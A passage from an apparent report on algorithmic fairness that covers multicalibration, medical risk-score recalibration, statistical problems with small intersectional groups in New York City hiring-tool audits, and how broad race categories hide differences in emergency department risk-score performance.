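The algorithm makes a correction only when the average error on T is greater than α, so each correction reduces the total squared error by at least α²|T|. For multiaccuracy, T is a whole subgroup and contains at least a share γ of the N people. The total squared error starts at no more than N and can't go below zero, so the algorithm makes at most 1/(α²γ) corrections. For multicalibration, T is only one band of a subgroup. If the bands are about α wide and the algorithm ignores any band with less than a share α² of its subgroup, the limit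 rises to 1/(α⁴γ). With α and γ both at 0.1, that is 100,000 corrections. When the algorithm estimates the errors from a sample, the limits grow by a constant factor.

The argument also explains why multicalibration sacrifices little accuracy, whereas in Kearns and colleagues' Learner–Auditor game, fairer models usually made more errors. But each correction adds another rule, which makes the model more complicated, as *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out.

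### Results for the Israeli patients

Barda and colleagues fitted their corrections on 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%. Their main measure was calibration-in-the-large, an odds ratio that compares the average observed risk with the average predicted risk. A value of 1 is ideal, and a value above 1 means the predicted risk is too low. The figures before and after correction come from a review by Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues (2026), *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle*.

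| | Heart score | Fracture score |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration-in-the-large before | 1.247 | 1.076 |
| Calibration-in-the-large after | 1.039 | 1.001 |
| Reduction in variance across subgroups | 98.8% | 94.3% |

The first two rows are apparently averages over subgroups, since both scores were already well calibrated overall. If the average predicted risk is 10%, a value of 1.247 means about 12.2% of people have the outcome, and 1.039 means about 10.3% do. The last row is more informative about fairness, because an average can look good even when predicted risks are far too high for some subgroups and far too low for others. A 98.8% fall in variance means the standard deviation across subgroups fell by 89%, compared with 76% for the fracture score.

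The algorithm that Tseng and colleagues describe compares predictions with outcomes across each whole subgroup, not within bands of predicted risk, so it is closer to multiaccuracy than to multicalibration. Calibration-in-the-large measures the same error that such an algorithm corrects. It does not show whether predictions are accurate both for patients with a score of 5% and for patients with a score of 20% in the same subgroup. For the heart score, the review also lists a calibration slope of 0.876, apparently after correction. A slope below 1 means that high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low, so some miscalibration probably remained.

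The study is still strong evidence that the method can correct subgroup averages, because it was large and tested the method on separate patients. But those patients came from the same health fund, and the study used existing records. It didn't test whether doctors made better decisions with the corrected scores.

### Groups the data can't show

The algorithm can correct a subgroup's scores only if the available data identify its members. Barda and colleagues could include immigration history because Clalit's records covered it, but a health fund without that information could not, however many patients it had. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues mention an extreme case in which the data show only whether each person belongs to a disadvantaged group. The best available score is then the same for every member of that group.

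Rare subgroups are a problem even when the data identify them. Suppose 3% of a subgroup have the outcome. With 5,000 members, the minimum in the Israeli study, the margin of error is about half a percentage point. With 200 members it is about 2.4 points, so the true risk could easily be 1% or 5%, and a "correction" might only be chasing chance. The number of records that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove to be sufficient is proportional to

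log|C| / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

where |C| is the number of subgroups. Adding subgroups is cheap because of the logarithm. Halving the minimum size nearly triples the requirement, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. Computing time is a separate obstacle. The basic algorithm checks the subgroups one by one, and finding a miscalibrated one faster is as hard as the agnostic learning problem from the previous section.

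Multicalibration also treats the recorded outcomes as correct. In the Californian data, the heart score's largest overestimate fell from 125% to 106% when researchers also counted heart attacks that appeared only as a secondary diagnosis. If hospitals miss more heart attacks in one group than in another, the algorithm will lower that group's predicted risk to match the faulty records. For a related reason, *Against reflexive recalibration* objects to adjusting a score without asking why it was wrong. The Framingham heart score came from a mostly white population, and the paper cites a study that recalibrated it for Japanese American men and other groups without discussing why it had overestimated their risk.

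### Calibrated scores and unequal errors

The conflict between calibration and equal error rates, described in the report's first section, applies here too. In the worked example, suppose doctors treat everyone with a score of at least 10%. Under the original score they treat all 4,000 patients, so the true and false positive rates are 100% for every group. The corrected score is accurate for all four combinations, but under it doctors treat everyone over 65 and nobody else. Both rates are then 100% for older patients and zero for younger ones, which is the largest possible gap, and the 80 younger patients who will have a heart attack or stroke go untreated.

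Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that such gaps do not necessarily indicate discrimination. They give the example of Tay-Sachs disease, which is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. An accurate genetic test score would probably have a higher false positive rate for Ashkenazi customers, and lowering their predicted risks to remove the gap would give them worse information. Multicalibration would stop the company from basing its predictions on ancestry alone when other data distinguish people within each group.

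This argument is convincing when the score is meant to inform the person it describes. It is weaker when a high score is a burden or when past discrimination caused the difference in risk, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be right in such cases. For heart disease, the evidence favours calibration. Stanford researchers compared recalibration by group with equalized odds for a risk calculator that guides prescriptions for Black and white women and men. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports that recalibration matched treatment guidelines better overall.

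An organisation that needs more equal error rates can also adjust the decisions afterwards. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) gives an efficient method for doing this when groups intersect. The best adjustment would use people's true probabilities, which are unknown, but a suitably multicalibrated score can be used in their place.

### When a separate correction helps

A developer with a fixed number of records must choose between using them all to train the model and keeping some back to correct it. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, running about 40,000 experiments with eight datasets and ten models. According to the summary in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026), ordinary calibration gave better multicalibration on some tasks than holding data back for a special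 algorithm. Isotonic regression, an ordinary calibration method, adjusts the scores to fit the outcomes without changing anyone's rank or using group membership.

This is consistent with the Israeli results. Barda and colleagues corrected existing scores that others had built on other populations, so using their records for correction didn't reduce the data available for training. Correction is most useful in that situation, and least useful when a developer can train a good model on ample data from the population it will serve.

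Newer algorithms have also changed the comparison. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta uses on hundreds of its models. The user lists features, such as age and country, instead of groups. The method then trains a series of small decision trees on those features and the model's current prediction. A branch can therefore pick out a subgroup within a score band, such as people over 65 with a current score near 8%, without anyone having listed that group. Because corrections disturb one another, the method repeats the training with the new predictions until accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

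On 11 public datasets, Tax and colleagues measured the miscalibration of whichever subgroup showed the strongest statistical evidence of it. They did this once for a short list of groups and once for a very large set of combinations. The average reductions, compared with an uncorrected model, were:

| Method | Short list of groups | Large set of combinations |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |
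| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% |

The original algorithm received the short list and did fairly well on the groups in it, but it barely helped the unlisted combinations. MCGrad did about equally well on both. Limiting MCGrad to one round more than doubled the remaining miscalibration on six of the 11 datasets. The measure is biased against small groups, because the same gap is weaker statistical evidence when a group has fewer people.

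At Meta, MCGrad beat the existing calibration method in live tests on 24 of 27 models. In a separate comparison of 120 models, it improved overall calibration for 86% of them. These results show that the correction is practical and usually improves predictions. Although the algorithm began as a fairness proposal, the results measure performance over all users, so they don't show that any particular minority is treated more fairly.

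A minority of models got worse. In a second comparison, which covered 65 models, overall calibration error rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, including training and test sets that clearly came from different populations.

### Carrying a corrected score to a new population

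The corrected score can stay accurate on average when the mix of ages differs between populations. Suppose each age group in a town has the same risk as in the worked example, but three quarters of the residents are over 65. The town's actual average risk is 0.75 × 16% + 0.25 × 4% = 13%. The original score still predicts 10%, while the corrected score predicts an average of 13% without any data from the town.

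If a new population is a mixture of subgroups from the collection, its average error is a weighted average of the errors in those subgroups, so it can't exceed α if none of them does. A common alternative, propensity scoring, gives more weight to records that resemble a particular target population, so an analyst has to redo it for each new target. In *Universal adaptability* (2022), Michael Kim, Christoph Kern and colleagues proposed an approach that competes with propensity scoring without needing to know the target in advance.

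The argument assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk in both places. If a new drug halves everyone's risk of a heart attack, the corrected score will be twice the true risk in every subgroup.

Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, tested the idea on real medical data. They corrected models for subgroups in one population and applied them to another. One experiment simulated a change of place and time, and the other simulated migration. In the new populations, the corrections reduced the average error in calibration-in-the-large by 71.8% and its variance across subgroups by 70.7%. The original Israeli study found larger variance reductions, of 98.8% and 94.3%, so some of the benefit may have been lost when the models were applied to new populations, although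 the two studies used different models and tests.

A recalibration in Singapore had more mixed results. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* reports that adjusting the Pooled Cohort Equations improved calibration across sex and ethnic groups in one Singaporean study. In a second, the adjusted equations still did better than the originals but misjudged the risk of Chinese men, Chinese women and Malay women.

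## New York City's hiring audits: when intersectional groups are small

The Israeli researchers in the previous section had about a million patients and could ignore any subgroup with fewer than 5,000. An employer who audits a hiring tool in New York City may have only a few hundred applicants, and the city requires a figure for each of 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. In one of the city's own examples, some of those figures are based on four people.

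### The legal case for combinations

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div.* (1976), Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women sued General Motors in a federal court in Missouri. The company had hired no Black women for a number of years, but it had hired white women, so the court saw no sex discrimination. The court thought the women should pursue their race claim by joining a separate lawsuit whose plaintiffs included Black men. It refused to treat Black women as a protected class of their own. In a passage that the Women's History Network quotes, it feared that classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination" would open a Pandora's box.

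The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the case in the 1989 article that introduced the term intersectionality. She argued that looking at one characteristic at a time considers only the otherwise privileged members of each group, treating Black men as representative of all Black people and white women as representative of all women. A Black woman whose treatment matches neither group's then has no claim.

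The court's worry about endless combinations was a poor reason to dismiss the women's claim, but dividing people into more groups does create a statistical problem, because each group contains fewer people.

### What the city requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, and the law was still in force when Cunningham and Witt (2026) reviewed it in August 2026.

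The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculations. If a tool selects people, the auditor finds each group's selection rate. If it scores them, the auditor finds the scoring rate, which is the share of the group with a score above the median for the whole sample. In both cases

impact ratio = group's rate / highest group's rate

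The auditor does this separately for two sexes, seven categories of race or ethnicity, and their 14 combinations, which makes 23 ratios. A ratio below 0.8 would breach the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no minimum. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no action in response to the results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

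The auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must give a reason and still publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. People whose sex or race is unknown are left out of all the rates, and the summary must state how many there are. Under the guidance, employers may not infer the missing race or sex. An employer with too little data can use records from other employers or "test data" from another source. The city has set no requirements for test data.

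According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the State Comptroller found in December 2025 that the city had identified one problem in 32 companies' published audits. State auditors reviewing the same audits identified at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75% of test calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible for enforcement. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

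### An audit with plenty of data

Eightfold sells software that scores how well a person's skills and experience match a job. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025) covers applications from 2023 and 2024. Eightfold ran the tests itself and BABL AI checked them. These are the results for the 14 combinations:

| | Women: applications | Women: scoring rate | Men: applications | Men: scoring rate |
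|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 1,421,541 | 69.6% | 861,116 | 63.8% |
| Two or more races | 393,436 | 69.3% | 323,120 | 64.8% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 23,790 | 69.3% | 19,616 | 64.3% |
| White | 2,537,756 | 68.9% | 2,268,943 | 63.7% |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 53,334 | 68.8% | 49,770 | 64.0% |
| Black or African American | 1,088,013 | 67.0% | 712,589 | 63.1% |
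| Asian | 1,451,870 | 63.1% | 2,353,117 | 65.1% |

The separate comparisons show that women have a slightly higher rate than men and that Asian applicants have the lowest rate of any race. In the combined categories, Asian men have the highest rate of any men, while Asian women and Black men share the lowest rate in the table. Among Asian applicants, women's rate is 2 percentage points lower than men's, whereas in every other category it is 4 to 6 points higher.

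Asian women have the lowest impact ratio, 63.1 / 69.6 = 0.907, which is well above four-fifths. Chance can't explain the gap, because the margin of error for Asian women is less than a tenth of a point. That margin would be somewhat larger if the audit counted people instead of applications, since one person can send many. About 94,000 more applications from Asian women would have scored above the median at the rate for Hispanic women. The audit can't show why the rates differ, because it pools every kind of job and the groups may have applied for different ones.

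The table covers 13.6 million applications. Another 53 million came from people of unknown sex and 60 million from people of unknown race, with a large overlap. Among women whose race is known, 67.6% of applications scored above the median, but among all women only 62.4% did. If Eightfold used the same median throughout, about 48% of the 2.6 million applications from women of unknown race must have scored above it. That is 0.72 times the rate for women whose race is known, a lower ratio than any in the audit. This may be because women who expect discrimination are less willing to state their race, or because some employers don't collect it and hire for different jobs, but the audit lacks the data to tell.

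Two of the published numbers are also wrong or inconsistent. The impact ratio for men appears as 0.932, but 0.599 / 0.624 is 0.960. The number of applications missing sex, race or both is smaller than the number missing race, which is impossible. BABL AI gave the audit a "pass" in every section, which means Eightfold's testing met BABL AI's criteria for complying with the law, but BABL AI expressly did not certify the software as free of bias.

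### How much the unknown applicants could matter

Missing data of this kind is normal. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they calculated the most extreme selection rates possible for each group. If x applicants are of unknown group, and all of them in fact belong to the group in question, then

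selected / (members + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (members + x)

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all the unknown applicants, and the upper limit if it selected them all. The city's rule includes an invented example with 250 unknown applicants, in which an employer selects 215 of 412 white men and 7 of 17 Native American women. The limits are 32% and 70% for the white men and 3% and 96% for the Native American women, so the audit barely narrows down the women's true selection rate.

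With these limits, 70% of the impact ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might really be below 0.8. They recognise that one group is unlikely to account for all the missing people. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

### What chance does to 14 groups

Even with complete data, small groups produce low ratios by chance. Suppose a tool selects 20% of every group, so there is no bias at all, and each of the 14 groups has 50 members. The standard error of a group's observed rate is

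√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

Among 14 independent draws from a normal distribution, the lowest and the highest are on average about 1.7 standard errors from the centre. The lowest observed rate will therefore be about 20 − 1.7 × 5.7 = 10.4% and the highest about 29.6%. The impact ratio for the unluckiest group is then 10.4 / 29.6 = 0.35, although the tool treats everyone alike. Larger groups reduce the problem slowly:

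| Members in each group | Typical lowest rate | Typical highest rate | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.4% | 29.6% | 0.35 |
| 200 | 15.2% | 24.8% | 0.61 |
| 940 | 17.8% | 22.2% | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 18.5% | 21.5% | 0.86 |

An unbiased tool that selects a fifth of applicants needs roughly 940 people in every group, or about 13,000 applicants in all, before its lowest ratio typically reaches 0.8. If it selects half, about 235 per group are enough.

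The lowest ratio depends on the number of groups as well as their size. If the 700 applicants in the first row were divided into 350 women and 350 men, the lower of the two ratios would typically be about 0.89. The city's formula lowers the ratios further because it divides by the highest group's selection rate, which in small samples is usually inflated by chance. Dividing by the overall rate of 20% would give the group with the lowest rate of the 14 a ratio of 0.52 instead of 0.35.

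Another of the city's invented examples concerns a tool that scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". They fall into 14 intersectional groups, with an average of 12 members each. The lowest ratio is 0.33, for Asian women, of whom 3 in 12 scored above the median. Chance alone would produce a lowest ratio of about 0.34 in 14 groups of that size, so 0.33 is not strong evidence of bias, though a reader might easily take it for that.

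Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits include at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined. Discrimination could produce that pattern, but so could chance, because those comparisons involve more and smaller groups than comparisons by sex alone. An audit with all 23 ratios contains 20 that can fall below 1. If each of those had an independent 4% probability of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would have at least one that did. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show that half the tools are biased.

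It doesn't clear them either, since some of the audits could hardly have detected bias. Gerchick and colleagues found one that used scores from a random number generator as its test data, so any gap in it could only be due to chance.

### Small groups in a real audit

DCI Consulting's *New York City Local Law 144 "Bias Audit" for HireVue* (2023), published by the drug company Pfizer, covers tests that HireVue sells for screening interns and new graduates. In the test of adaptability, 56% of the 63 women of two or more races reached the middle or top tier. Their impact ratio was 0.79, the only one below four-fifths for any intersectional group on that test. With only 63 people, the margin of error on the 56% is about 12 percentage points either way. In the tests of communication and dependability, which also had 63 women in this category, their ratios were 0.95 and 0.96.

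Because DCI Consulting combines results from several employers, it divides by the highest rate among groups with enough data across those employers, which is not always the highest rate overall. This makes the ratios less dependent on chance but can hide gaps. In the agreeableness test, the reference group was Black women, 62% of whom reached the upper tiers, although 76% of Asian women did. The published ratio is 1.22 for Asian women and 0.94 for Black men. Measured against Asian women, Black men would have a ratio of roughly 0.94 / 1.22 = 0.77, though the two groups' results may come from different sets of employers. Over half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contain a ratio above 1, which can't happen under the city's definition.

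### Leaving small groups out

The simplest response is to drop groups that are too small to measure, as the city's 2% option allows. In the city's example with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.8 is 0.79, for the 17 Native American women. Selecting one more of them would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so an auditor could reasonably leave this group out.

But 2% is a share of the data, and the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people. The city's culture-fit example has two groups of four people, and each of them makes up 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor must include them. Eightfold's 19,616 applications from Pacific Islander men make up 0.14% of its table, so BABL AI could have omitted the group's ratio, even though the margin of error on its rate is under one point. (The audit includes it anyway.)

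Gerchick and colleagues found that the missing ratios are often those of Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. DCI Consulting's tables have empty rows for both groups. For each employer, DCI requires a group to make up at least 2% of the sample and to have at least three members above the threshold and three below. The second condition avoids unstable ratios, but it would also exclude a group of 40 people of whom the tool selected only two, even though an audit should find such a result.

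Combining data from many employers makes groups larger but loses detail about each employer. Employers set different cutoffs, so the pooled rate can look fine even when one company's cutoff excludes nearly everyone in a group. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its published audit contained.

### Smoothing the rates

Differential fairness, a definition that James Foulds and colleagues proposed for intersectional groups, compares every pair of groups on every outcome. A tool satisfies it at level ε if, for any groups s and t and any outcome y,

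e^(−ε) ≤ P(y | s) / P(y | t) ≤ e^ε

When ε = 0, all groups have identical rates, and an impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to ε = 0.22. Because the definition covers rejections as well as selections, it is stricter than an impact ratio when selection is common. If a tool rejects 5% of one group and 10% of another, the impact ratio is 0.95, but the second group is twice as likely to be rejected, so ε is at least 0.69.

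A limit on the combinations also protects the larger groups. The selection rate for all Black applicants is a weighted average of the rates for Black men and Black women, so it can't be higher or lower than both. The earlier example of a tool that selects only Black men and white women shows that a limit on the larger groups doesn't necessarily protect the combinations.

Like the city's ratio, ε depends on the most extreme groups and is therefore very sensitive to chance. If a tool selects none of a group's five members, the ratio is zero and ε is infinite. Foulds and colleagues deal with this by adding a small number α to the count of each outcome before calculating the rate:

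smoothed rate = (selected + α) / (members + 2α)

With α = 1, a group with 0 selected out of 5 gets a rate of 1/7, or 14%, while a group with 200 out of 1,000 stays close to 20%. The formula pulls small groups' rates towards 50%, which inflates them if the tool selects few people overall.

An auditor could instead pull small groups' selection rates towards the overall rate. In the example with 50 people per group, adding 50 imaginary applicants to each group, with 20% of them selected, would halve every group's distance from 20%. The typical lowest ratio would rise from 0.35 to 0.61. Real gaps would also halve, so a group with a true rate of 10% would appear at about 15%. An auditor who smooths the rates this way is therefore assuming that small groups are treated much like everyone else, which is what the audit is supposed to check.

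### Confidence intervals

An auditor can instead publish each rate with a range of plausible values. For a group of 50 with an observed rate of 20%, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 31%. Readers can then see that the figure is weak evidence, and the auditor doesn't have to drop the group or alter its rate.

With 14 groups, however, there is about a 51% chance that at least one of the 95% intervals will miss the true rate. The standard correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by 14, which widens the margin for a group of 50 from 11 points to 16.5. This makes false alarms rare but real bias very hard to detect. Suppose the tool selects 20% of applicants overall but only 10% of one group of 50. Taking the 20% as known, an auditor would detect the difference 43% of the time without the correction and 3% with it.

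Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds flag noise in small groups and miss real differences in large ones. The HireVue and Eightfold audits contain examples of both. A ratio of 0.79 for 63 women may be noise, while a ratio of 0.907 for 1.5 million applications certainly reflects a difference in scores. Ferrara proposes testing large groups with a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error, and small groups with a Bayesian calculation, because the standard error is unreliable when there are few people.

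### Counting only what chance can't explain

A test gives a yes-or-no answer, which says nothing about the size of the gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the interval into a score called significant excess. The auditor takes the gap between a group's rate and everyone else's, finds its confidence interval from ℓ to u, and calculates

excess = max(0, ℓ) if the gap is positive, or max(0, −u) if it is negative

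This is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval. If the interval includes zero, the excess is zero.

In the city's example with 2,571 applicants, the rate for the 17 Native American women is 6 points below everyone else's, but a simple 95% interval runs from −30 to +17. Because that interval includes zero, their excess is zero. The rate for the 412 white men is 5.5 points above everyone else's, with an interval from about 0.3 to 10.8, so their excess is 0.3 points. Every other group has an excess of zero. The new measure therefore gives weak evidence of an advantage for white men, whereas the impact ratio had flagged Native American women. Correcting for 14 comparisons reduces the white men's excess to zero as well.

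*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* also applies the idea to training. Methods that penalize every observed gap can make a model less accurate to remove gaps that are only noise in the training data. The paper's method, SAFER, mainly penalizes the part of a gap that exceeds what chance could produce, and keeps a small penalty on gaps in general. It treats the threshold for chance as fixed during training, so that training can't lower the penalty just by making the model's results look more uncertain. On three standard datasets and modified versions of them, SAFER balanced accuracy and fairness better than existing methods when groups were small.

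The drawback is that the smallest groups nearly always score zero. A tool that badly mistreats a group of 17 people can have the same excess as one that treats them perfectly, so a developer who aims for a low average score has little reason to look further. Ferrara's thesis offers a partial remedy, which is to calculate the smallest gap an audit could detect at each group size. This marks out a "no-power zone" where the data can't settle the question. With 14 groups and an overall selection rate of 20%, a group whose true rate is 10% needs about 200 members for an audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the true rate is 16%, exactly four-fifths of the overall rate, the group needs about 1,400.

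## Emergency department risk scores: what broad race categories hide

Dividing people too finely makes an audit's figures unreliable, as New York's hiring audits show, but a category as broad as "Asian" can combine people for whom a score works well with people for whom it works badly. American health records often contain only the broad category, so researchers could seldom check how much this matters.

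*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 418,000 visits by 201,000 people to the emergency department of a Boston hospital to check whether broad race categories hide differences in how well risk scores perform. Patients could describe themselves by a broad category or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese", which gave 26 detailed groups within four broad categories (Asian, Black, Hispanic or Latino, and white). Within each category, patients who gave only the broad answer count as one of the detailed groups. They account for 92% of visits by white patients but only 9% of visits by Hispanic patients.

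The study covers three outcomes: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (6%), and a return to the emergency department within three days (3%). It tests five scores. NEWS and CART are existing scores based on age and vital signs. The other three are statistical models, one for each outcome, which the researchers trained on 64 facts about each patient, not including race. They measured performance in four ways:

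- The false positive rate.
- The false negative rate, which is the share of patients with the outcome whom the score fails to flag.
- AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it.
- AUPRC, which summarizes precision across all possible cutoffs.

### Differences within the categories

The researchers tested whether at least one detailed group's results differed significantly from those of its broad category as a whole, for each outcome, measure and broad category. With the trained models, they found a difference in 34 of 48 cases after correcting for 312 comparisons. The margins of error for these models come from reshuffling the same patients 1,000 times, so they probably understate how much the results would vary with a new set of patients. The researchers used a more standard method for NEWS and CART and still found differences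 in 22 of the 48 cases for NEWS and 32 for CART.

*Using broad race categories in medicine hides true health risks* (Waldron, 2023) lists the groups that stood out repeatedly: Brazilians and Russians among white patients, Koreans and Southeast Asians among Asian patients, and all three specific groups among Black patients. For Brazilians, AUPRC was significantly worse than for white patients overall on all three outcomes. An audit by broad category could not have found this, because Brazilians accounted for only 0.6% of white patients' visits. If their error rate were 20 percentage points higher than other white patients', the average for white patients would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points.

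Movva and colleagues also compared the standard deviation of results across the four broad categories with the average standard deviation among the detailed groups within a category. The spread within categories was larger for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, and sometimes more than twice as large. To allow for chance, the researchers repeated the comparison with the broad categories cut down to the average size of a detailed group, and the result held. But two very large groups raise that average to about 7,000 patients, while the typical detailed group has about 900, so chance may still account for part of the result.

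### How an average can hide its parts

In this invented example, a score is meant to flag patients who are about to become critically ill. Categories A and B each have two parts, and the table shows the share of critically ill patients the score misses.

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 10% | 19% |
| Part 2 | 30% | 21% |
| Average if the parts are equal in size | 20% | 20% |
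| Average if part 2 is four fifths of the category | 26% | 20.6% |
| Average if part 1 is four fifths of the category | 14% | 19.4% |

A hospital where the parts are equal in size would find no gap between A and B, even though the score misses three times as many patients in one part of A as in the other. A second hospital would conclude that the score is worse for A, and a third that it is worse for B. All three use the same score, and its performance within each part is the same at every hospital.

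The makeup of real categories varies this much from place to place. In Boston, people who identified as Chinese made 40% of the visits by Asian patients, and those who identified as Indian made 8%. The largest Asian group was Indian in one large Californian health system and Filipino in another.

### Two Californian studies of heart risk

Those two health systems have since provided larger tests of the same idea. Both tests used PREVENT, a set of race-free equations that the American Heart Association introduced in 2023 to improve on the Pooled Cohort Equations.

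*PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 542,848 adults in Southern California for up to ten years and divided the average predicted risk by the observed rate of heart disease and stroke. A ratio above 1 means the prediction was too high. The last column converts each ratio into the actual risk of a group whose average prediction is 10%.

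| | Predicted / observed | Actual risk if 10% is predicted |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.84 | 11.9% |
| Asian, all groups | 1.18 | 8.5% |
| Southeast Asian, except Vietnamese | 1.04 | 9.6% |
| Korean | 1.39 | 7.2% |

Adjusting predictions based on the figure for all Asian patients would still leave them too high for Koreans and make them too low for Southeast Asians.

Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, studied 361,778 patients in Northern California. They calculated calibration slopes and took a slope below 1 to mean that predictions were too high. The slope was 0.84 for Asian patients as a whole, but 0.99 for Indian patients and 0.73 for Chinese patients. Among Hispanic patients, subgroup slopes were close to the overall slope of 1.02, but half of these patients were grouped as "other Hispanic", which could hide further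 differences.

Both studies show that the Asian category hides real differences. They give less support to the idea that differences within categories are usually larger than differences between them. The range within the Asian category is about as large as the gap between Asian and white patients in the first study, and somewhat smaller than that gap in the second.

### Where the differences come from

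Movva and colleagues found no significant relation between a group's size in the training data and how well models predicted admission or critical illness for that group, though they found some for return visits. They found three other differences between the detailed groups.

First, the outcomes are more common in some groups than in others. This directly affects AUPRC, because a random score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate. Across the 26 groups, AUPRC and both error rates were correlated with how often the outcome occurred. Brazilians, Koreans and Southeast Asians had unusual outcome rates as well as unusual results.

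Second, illnesses differ between groups within the same broad race category. Hypothyroidism was 2.9 times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients, and one form of heart failure was nine times as common among Russian patients as among other white patients. These are among the most extreme of about 150,000 comparisons, so they overstate the typical difference. Black patients who named a specific group, such as Cape Verdean, had fewer long-term illnesses than those who didn't. The researchers suggest that more of the patients who named a group may be immigrants, who are often healthier than people of similar background born in the United States.

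Third, the same facts about a patient can imply different risks in different groups. Nurses rate each case's severity from 1 to 5. In three of the four broad categories, the relation between this rating and critical illness varied between detailed groups. A model that gives the rating one fixed weight can't fit all of these groups.

### When a gap does not mean worse treatment

Emma Pierson, the study's senior author, says in Waldron's article that it is "potentially a problem" if a score works better for some groups, because its errors may affect some groups more than others. Whether a gap in performance is a problem depends on which of the three causes produced it. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups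 whose risks are distributed differently.

A hypothetical hospital uses a risk score that is exactly right for every patient. Each patient's risk is either 20% or 60%, and the hospital flags those above 50%. Groups C and D each have 1,000 patients.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 20% risk | 800 | 500 |
| Patients with a 60% risk | 200 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 80 / 720 = 11% | 200 / 600 = 33% |
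| False negative rate | 160 / 280 = 57% | 100 / 400 = 25% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Two patients with the same risk get the same decision regardless of group, yet three of the four measures in the Boston study differ between groups, and the fourth would too. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Error rates average over everybody, including people whose risk is far from the cutoff, whereas unfair treatment would mean applying a different cutoff to one group or misjudging its members' risk.

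The results for Brazilian patients resemble those for group C. Doctors admitted them less often than other white patients, and the model gave them fewer false positives and more false negatives. Movva and colleagues say the model underpredicts Brazilian patients' risk, but a lower admission rate would produce the same errors even if every predicted risk were right.

Calibration is a better test, because it compares predictions with outcomes among people who have the same score. Movva and colleagues found that in 8 of 12 cases, at least one detailed group's calibration error differed significantly from that of its broad category. But their measure is unreliable for small groups. It divides a group's visits into tenths and averages the absolute errors, so chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. With about 54 visits by Korean patients in each tenth, even a perfectly calibrated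 admission score would appear wrong by 4 or 5 percentage points. The Californian studies are stronger evidence of miscalibration because their groups are much larger.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend that auditors state how they think the groups differ before interpreting a gap in performance. If only the mix of patients differs, and patients with the same symptoms have the same risk in every group, a model based on those symptoms can be the best available for each group despite the gap. An auditor can test this by weighting the patients so that the groups have the same mix of symptoms, then comparing performance. If the gap disappears, the difference in mix explains it. If patients with the same symptoms have different risks in different groups, the model's risk estimates are wrong for some groups, and information about group membership or the cause of the difference would improve them.

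The Boston data show both kinds of difference. For admission and critical illness, letting each fact have a different weight in each detailed group significantly improved the fit in all four broad categories. So the mix of patients probably can't explain the whole gap, although these tests don't show how much it leaves unexplained.

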